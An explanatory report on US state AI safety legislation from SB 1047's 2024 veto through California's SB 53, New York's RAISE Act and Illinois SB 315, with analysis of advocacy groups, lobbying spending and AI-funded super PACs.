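The state Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version by 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final text the next day by 29 to 9. The rise from one Senate opponent to nine suggests that the campaign against the bill swayed some legislators, but far too few to block its passage.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, close to his deadline. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill could hold back useful innovation.

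Alexander doubted that anyone held this view, because opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave smaller models alone. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made nearly the same argument in April, when it said that small models could pose "much greater risks" than large ones. This is an odd reason to prefer no law at all, but the coalition did not want California to regulate small models instead, and Newsom didn't propose a bill that would.

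Alexander offers a political explanation. Ron Conway, a technology investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Two other influential investors, Reid Hoffman and Tan, also opposed it. This gives Newsom a possible motive, but no direct evidence shows that any of them changed his mind. Newsom had also heard from Pelosi and other prominent congressional Democrats who opposed the bill.

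The sponsors chose their author well. Wiener already cared about the subject and had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee, KQED reported. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict the choice of such a productive ally. The sponsors gave him technical detail, a witness and a coalition. The bill passed comfortably, as sponsored bills often do in California, although Wiener might have passed a simpler version without them.

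That help with writing a bill was of little use in getting Newsom to sign it, which would have taken persuasion or pressure. Alexander thinks the opponents won because they had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement had barely existed that long. The sponsors had also failed to save the Frontier Model Division.

Calvin had said before the final votes that work on a failed bill need not be wasted. He compared political support to a muscle that grows with use, and noted that Wiener had needed at least three attempts to pass a simple bill on car break-ins. He admitted that the opponents had grown stronger too. After the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and in 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower follow-up, SB 53.

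## The state laws that followed: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, a year to the day after he vetoed the earlier bill. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. All three laws require less of developers than SB 1047 would have, although Illinois brought back the mandatory audits that California and New York had dropped.

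### California's second attempt

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice (by then usually called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor was a new advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, which replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Thomas Woodside, who had worked on SB 1047 at the Action Fund, co-founded the Secure AI Project, and his former colleague Nathan Calvin became Encode's general counsel. Both appear in Encode's (2025) press release welcoming the bill's main amendments.

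Wiener's first version of SB 53 only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0. He added the rules on safety plans and incident reports in July 2025, when his chances had improved because Congress had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had published its final report.

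That group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and assessments by outside experts. Newsom's 2024 veto message had objected to a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Now his own experts had done the research, and their report gave the sponsors a new argument, because another veto would mean rejecting advice he had asked for. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, pointed out that the new protections were the ones his commission had recommended.

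In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up more of the group's advice. According to its *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have to define capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and disclose when a model crossed one and what they had done about it. They would also have to disclose whether they could still shut a model down in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. Annual outside audits would start in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

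Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same limit and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The July version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk. CSIS thinks this clause might have eased Newsom's concern, but Wiener dropped it before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so the size of the models was probably not his main reason for vetoing SB 1047.

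### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold if its developer adds another 3 × 10^25. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

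The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Federal drafts later adopted the same thresholds. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

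Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers much the same subjects as the one in the later Obernolte–Trahan draft. Developers must review it every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and the large ones must add a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

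None of this sets a standard for how safe a model must be. A company has to explain how it approaches each subject, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its promises. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A commitment to test every model for biological risk before release is much easier to violate than a commitment to test "where appropriate." Competitors, journalists and safety groups can at least compare the frameworks and point out such differences.

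Late amendments weakened the bill considerably. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 changes meant to satisfy opponents. Wiener removed the 2030 audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and the requirement that companies publish their assessments of internal risks. Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves.

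A less noticed change, to the definition of a critical safety incident, may matter as much as the penalty. The July version of the bill counted any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The final law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule, even though a warning would be most useful then.

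Anthropic supported the bill, along with unions, civil society organisations and AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Three other trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to react to the September text.

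Some advocates of regulation thought SB 53 was too weak to copy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the working group's report: "Transparency alone is insufficient".

### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, began writing the RAISE Act before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he said he finished a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers, who returned it with edits. He sent a second draft in December, got more edits, published the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June.

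The companies the bill would regulate could therefore comment on it about seven months before the public saw it. Bores told City & State (2025) that he wanted to avoid rules impossible to comply with. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that certain Californian venture capital groups had declined to comment on the drafts and then spent heavily to defeat the bill.

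The advocacy groups' role in drafting the RAISE Act is less clear. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, counts it among the state bills he helped advance, and the Secure AI Project also backed it. But Bores probably needed less technical help than Wiener did. He has a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning and worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, including at the data company Palantir.

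He called the bill "simplified and streamlined", according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*. He had clearly studied why SB 1047 failed in California. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint from MIT Technology Review, describes a January 2025 draft that kept SB 1047's safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection but had no new state agency, no public computing cluster and no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

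Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said this draft defined harm only as catastrophe and so overlooked workers under surveillance and the strain that data centres put on local power grids. Critics had made the same complaint about the Horizon fellows. Bores replied to Brennan that he had other bills on present harms. He also said the RAISE Act was "not talking about any model that exists right now", though this would not have stayed true for long.

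The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. It was stricter in several ways than the law California adopted that autumn. It banned the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required safety plans to describe protections that would appropriately reduce that risk if they worked. It also defined large developers by what they had spent on computing. Transformer pointed out that this could cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to do large training runs but has no revenue.

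Unlike Newsom, Governor Kathy Hochul could sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in the next session, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, complaining in an accompanying memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The second chamber passed the agreed changes on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

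The changes replaced much of the bill with California's text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions clause by clause. The changes removed the annual audits, the whistleblower protections and the ban on risky releases. New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, revenue threshold and framework requirements. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

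New York still kept or added some rules of its own. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a fee towards the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law and can make further rules, including on what companies must report or publish.

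That last power may matter more than anything Bores lost. In California, a state department sends the legislature recommendations each year, but only the legislature can change whom the law covers. New York's office can ask for more information as models change, without a new bill. New York therefore has something like the Frontier Model Division that Wiener cut from SB 1047.

### Audits return in Illinois

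Representative Daniel Didech had proposed mandatory audits in an earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also covered chatbots used by children. SB 315 kept the audit requirement but dropped the chatbot provisions. Didech sponsored SB 315 in the House and Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it in the Senate.

Illinois SB 315 was much less divisive than SB 1047. The House passed it unanimously in late May 2026, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028.

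Illinois SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

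The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and can withhold trade secrets and security details from them.

The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a framework promises one test for biological risk before each release. An auditor would object if the company skipped the test, but would have no clear duty to object if the test was too easy. Auditors need no licence, and each developer chooses its own. Critics later raised the concern that Anthropic's draft federal bill would lead developers to seek out the most lenient auditor. The same concern applies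 to the Illinois law, although Illinois does make the signed findings public.

Even so, the yearly audit that Illinois requires fixes a weakness in SB 53. California's attorney general can act against a company that breaks its own framework, but would usually learn of the breach only from a whistleblower, a leak or an accident.

### What survived from SB 1047

The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws as they now stand.

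| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
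| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk | None | None | None |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
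| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | No special protection | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | None | None | None |
| Public computing cluster | Plan only | Plan only | None | None |

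The provisions that survived best require companies to document their safety practices and report incidents. All three laws require safety plans and incident reports, and all use the 10^26 threshold. The planning and reporting duties built on what large developers had already promised. Bores told Transformer that he wrote the RAISE Act because companies were not living up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House.

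The later state laws keep none of the SB 1047 provisions that could stop or delay a model's release. CSIS notes that no later bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and that negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered one. SB 53 and its successors also omit SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which had worried developers of open models.

Audits are the one major idea that was dropped and later came back. They were in SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it, in SB 53 for about two months, and in an earlier text of the RAISE Act, but only Illinois kept them in its final law. A provision that a veto or amendments remove in one state may still become law in another.

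The penalties are small for the companies concerned. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California allows up to $1 million for any violation. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reports that the New York bill, as introduced, set penalties at up to 5% of a developer's total computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A company that spent $1 billion on computing would have faced up to $50 million, then $150 million.

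The number of companies the laws cover is also uncertain. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, were above 10^26 operations in May 2026. That is probably an undercount, since developers rarely publish these figures and the laws also count computation used after the initial training. Regulators enforcing the threshold will mostly depend on companies to report whether they exceed it.

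### How the text moved between states

The Secure AI Project is the clearest link between the three laws. It sponsored SB 53 and backed both the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Encode worked on at least SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An advocate who has been through one state's negotiations can tell a legislator in the next which clauses companies accepted, which they fought and what wording settled the dispute. This is the free expert help that Hall and Deardorff describe, and it takes less work to provide each time because most of the text is already written.

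The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects that a framework must cover match SB 53 almost word for word. Its 72-hour deadline, ownership statements and higher penalties for repeat violations follow New York's law. Its audit clause closely resembles the one that New York removed, and both require hiring a third party every year and publishing a redacted report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* concludes that Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from the other two states.

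But matching text doesn't prove that an advocacy group carried it. Anyone can copy a public law, and legislators have good reason to copy one that a governor has signed and the companies can accept. Wiener, Bores and Didech also know each other. In 2026 they jointly asked AI companies for an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. They could have shared the text without help, but advocacy groups took part in each campaign, so the groups probably helped.

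### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic had hesitated over it, but both endorsed SB 315. Transformer takes this as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome. They would already have to publish frameworks and report incidents in California and New York, so the main new requirement in Illinois was an audit by a firm they chose. The law also binds their competitors, including any that have been less careful about publishing safety plans.

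Anthropic had to change its position less. It had supported SB 53, and CSIS notes that in 2025 the company published a proposal for legislators with much the same measures.

OpenAI seems to have had federal legislation in mind. On 2 June 2026, days after the Illinois vote, it published a plan for federal regulation that Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state laws into a national one. A company that wants a single national rule based on state law has a reason to help make those state laws alike. Supporting a mild bill in Illinois would also have made it easier for OpenAI to argue that it opposes inconsistent rules, not safety rules in general.

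In 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed AI safety provisions as part of a large economic development bill. OpenAI, however, opposed these provisions, as did Google, while Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project supported them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's head of state policy said the Senate's version "raises the bar on AI safety". If he was right that the version went further than earlier laws, OpenAI's opposition fits the theory that the company wants state laws to match each other.

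### Massachusetts, Michigan and beyond

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold's frontier model bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), came out of committee in October 2025. It closely followed SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and no compulsory audits. A proposed House amendment, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, repeats California's list of subjects a framework must cover nearly verbatim, so SB 53 has in effect become the model bill for other states.

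Michigan's HB 4668 would require audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would cover companies that have spent more than $100 million on training models in the past year and more than $5 million on a single one. CSIS thinks the lower figure is aimed at cheap but capable models like China's DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost its developer only $6 million. The laws in force would miss such a model if its training stayed below 10^26 operations. The bill was not close to passing in mid-2026, and CSIS thinks the legislature might drop the coverage of cheaper models, as New York did.

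In November 2025, Bores mentioned similar efforts in Vermont and Colorado. By July 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier safety laws.

### The case against state rules

Opponents of these laws argue that companies cannot sensibly follow different rules in each state. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws and warned of "50 discordant" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, told legislators that a patchwork of rules could harm the consumers it was meant to protect, partly by making disclosures about AI products confusing.

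Lawyers who advise the companies disagree about how fragmented the state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard. State lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to the Daily Herald, so a large developer can hardly avoid those states.

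For now the second description is more accurate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) found that the California and New York laws cover the same developers, apart from a few extra conditions in New York, such as an exemption for university research. Where the three laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. None of the main duties in one state requires what another state forbids. The company must still deal with three regulators, and it must file separate ownership statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois.

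Bores partly agrees with the critics. He told Tech Brew that a federal law would be the best solution for many of these issues and that 50 permanent sets of rules would be bad. But he thinks states should experiment first because they can correct mistakes faster. By his count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

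The Secure AI Project wants a federal deal too, but on better terms. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Transformer that safety advocates would not accept a weak deal on preemption and "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books." At the time, Representative Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a pause on state AI laws. Once Illinois also required audits, a federal deal that required only transparency would have removed a protection Illinois had already enacted.

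The Illinois law includes a version of this bargain. A developer can comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least as strict as the state's. California and New York accept federal rules only as a substitute for their incident reports. The Illinois clause does not bind Congress, which could still override all three laws, but it shows federal negotiators what Illinois would consider a fair exchange.

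The FRONTIER Act requires audits, which fits Wisor's prediction, but its sponsors published their much longer draft only about a week after the Illinois vote and must have written most of it before the vote. The bill would also override the state laws, so advocates who wanted states to stay free to go further did not get the deal they sought.

Transformer reports that advocates are already discussing state accreditation of auditors, state safety standards and compulsory tests of the models themselves. If Illinois accredited one set of auditors and New York another, or each state required its own tests before release, companies could no longer comply everywhere by following the strictest rule. Under Wisor's strategy, each further step would give advocates more to bargain with in Congress, but it would also make the complaint about a patchwork of state laws more accurate.

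## How much influence these channels had, and who opposed them

Fellows, research institutes and advocacy groups worked on or near most of the AI safety bills of 2023 to 2026. It is much harder to show that those bills would have been different without them.

As with the state laws, matching text doesn't show who caused the match. A legislator in Illinois could have copied the 10^26 threshold from California's law without speaking to anyone at RAND or the Secure AI Project.

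Lawmakers also choose helpers who already agree with them, so comparing offices with and without fellows can overstate the fellows' influence. Suppose eight of ten offices with a fellow introduce an AI bill, and two of ten offices without a fellow do. The difference is six bills, but if six of the host offices would have introduced a bill anyway, the fellows account for at most two.

A fairer test would compare offices that hosted fellows with offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Horizon says most of its fellows receive several offers, so such offices must exist, and Horizon could identify them from its records. The comparison would still be imperfect, since fellows probably pick the offices where they expect to get the most done.

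### What researchers have found

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues come closest to studying the AI safety network itself in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe it as an epistemic community, a group of experts who share both values and ideas about what counts as good evidence. They argue that four of its activities reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They also argue that the community keeps its influence because its members work throughout companies, universities and policy organisations.

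This helps explain how a fellow, a think tank researcher and a grantmaker can favour the same policy without anyone giving instructions. But the study is about how the community forms its beliefs, and it did not trace those beliefs into a bill.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts mainly feared that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. These are the impressions of a small group, and the number of experts who mentioned a method is weak evidence of how well it works.

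*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. The study used 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal rules and requests for information on AI to test the common fear that companies swamp regulators with technical material nobody else can match. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not cover private meetings, however, and a company with good access may not need a well-referenced public comment.

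Regulators may pay attention to a comment without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The best evidence on Congress is not specific to AI. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations produced between 1998 and 2021. When government bodies cited documents that drew on scientific research, those documents came most often from think tanks, and this was especially true of Congress.

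Congressional committees also favoured their allies, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. Kim and colleagues studied about 33,000 House documents and 16,000 Senate ones, and found that committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control. The study also found that think tank documents citing science were less divided by ideology, which gives institutes such as RAND and CSET a practical reason to stay technical. But a committee can cite a report to support a decision it has already made, and the data end before the AI safety groups' main push in Washington.

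Experiments can separate cause from selection better than citation counts can. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of those members were campaign donors, but the group revealed this only to a random selection of the offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew the members were donors. Groups without campaign money can still get meetings, as Hall and Deardorff say, but donations seem to improve access to senior officials.

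That experiment measured access, and there is much less evidence on what offices do with the information. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, sent questionnaires to twelve decision makers in North America and Europe. A senator among them said he could not cover all his subjects without interest groups, but that he checks their claims, asks them who disagrees, and discounts any group that leaves out a major objection. This is one anonymous politician's account of his own conduct, so it is weak evidence, but his rule would be sensible for an office with a fellow.

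### Lobbyists and money

Companies employ far more lobbyists than safety groups do. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted about 1,300 federal lobbyists working on AI each year from 2020 to 2022. The count includes lobbyists who worked on data centres and self-driving vehicles. It rose to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when it was just over a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

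In 2025, companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring of AI lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 of these lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. The Center for AI Policy, which wrote the 2024 model bill, had a team of three, according to the congressional data service Legis1.

The count overstates the opposition to AI safety laws, because most of these lobbyists work on many subjects. The American Hospital Association's 28 lobbyists, for example, probably spent little time on frontier models.

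Lobbying spending is also very uneven. From the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025, the Center for AI Policy spent $531,720 and OpenAI spent about $3.5 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the group's 2025 lobbying spending at about $420,000, a figure the site could not verify. Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying that year, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). That is about 250 times as much, but it covered all the issues they lobbied on, not only AI.

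OpenAI and Anthropic are now catching up with the older companies in lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reprinted these figures from the *Financial Times*.

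POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

Published totals for lobbying spending differ, possibly because only some include payments to outside lobbying firms. The *Financial Times* says OpenAI's spending nearly doubled in a year, which implies a little over $1.1 million for the first half of 2025, while the Brennan Center reports more than $1.7 million. These differences hardly affect the comparison between companies and safety groups, because the gap in their spending is so large.

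The effect of this spending is less clear. Tanglis and O'Grady think lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation, and Congress did fail to regulate while lobbying boomed. But bills also attract lobbyists, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, so some of the growth in lobbying is probably a response to the threat of regulation.

The companies also want different things. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026 and has supported several state safety laws, although its draft federal bill disappointed the groups that had worked with the company. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

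Lobbying is also only one kind of spending. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025, estimated at $409 million, were nearly four times what the eleven companies spent on lobbying. Much of that money paid for laboratory research, and tax law prevents most of the rest from being spent on lobbying. The safety side has few lobbyists but a fairly large number of researchers, which is roughly what Jason Green-Lowe complained about.

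### Pressure on the groups themselves

Some opponents targeted the organisations as well as their bills. In November 2024, four months after he questioned federal agencies about fellows, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act through its American activities. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department.

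The law covers work for foreign organisations as well as foreign governments, so the question had some basis. It exempts academic work but not political activity. An institute that publishes research and answers questions about it therefore faces much less legal risk than one that sends people to promote a bill. Cruz's request does not appear to have led to any charge, and Garland left office two months later. But suspicion of foreign influence could by itself make a congressional office reluctant to deal with an institute.

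In August 2025, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin (a subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony). Calvin made this public in October and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas.

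The demands were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from converting to a for-profit structure. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised fair questions about who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

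Kwon's explanation justifies asking about Musk's money, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for an advocate's messages to legislators about a bill that OpenAI would have to obey. Some OpenAI employees were uneasy, and Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." A small nonprofit also has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, whatever the motive.

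The same month, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that Anthropic was scaring lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt start-ups and protect Anthropic. His opinion mattered to the company, which had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a blog post stressing Anthropic's cooperation with the administration. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies.

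Amodei was right about SB 53, which gives start-ups a small advantage over Anthropic by placing lighter duties on smaller companies. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked a year later, is better evidence of capture because it would have made the rules for the company's own industry weak and hard to strengthen. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about this kind of capture.

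### The super PACs

The largest effort against state AI laws was the election spending of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

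The network copied the crypto industry, whose super PAC Fairshake had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties.

Safety advocates answered with Public First, a rival network led by two former congressmen, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition probably matters less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for issue campaigns and save other donations for elections. In July 2026 Public First Action started a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First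 Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Donors on both sides came mostly from the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. That is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

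The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher.

Both networks got little for their money. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and still lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who had written a law it disliked, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising comments Bores made to The Intercept, reports that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. The attacks on him do not seem to have scared legislators elsewhere, since the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it a few weeks before the primary.

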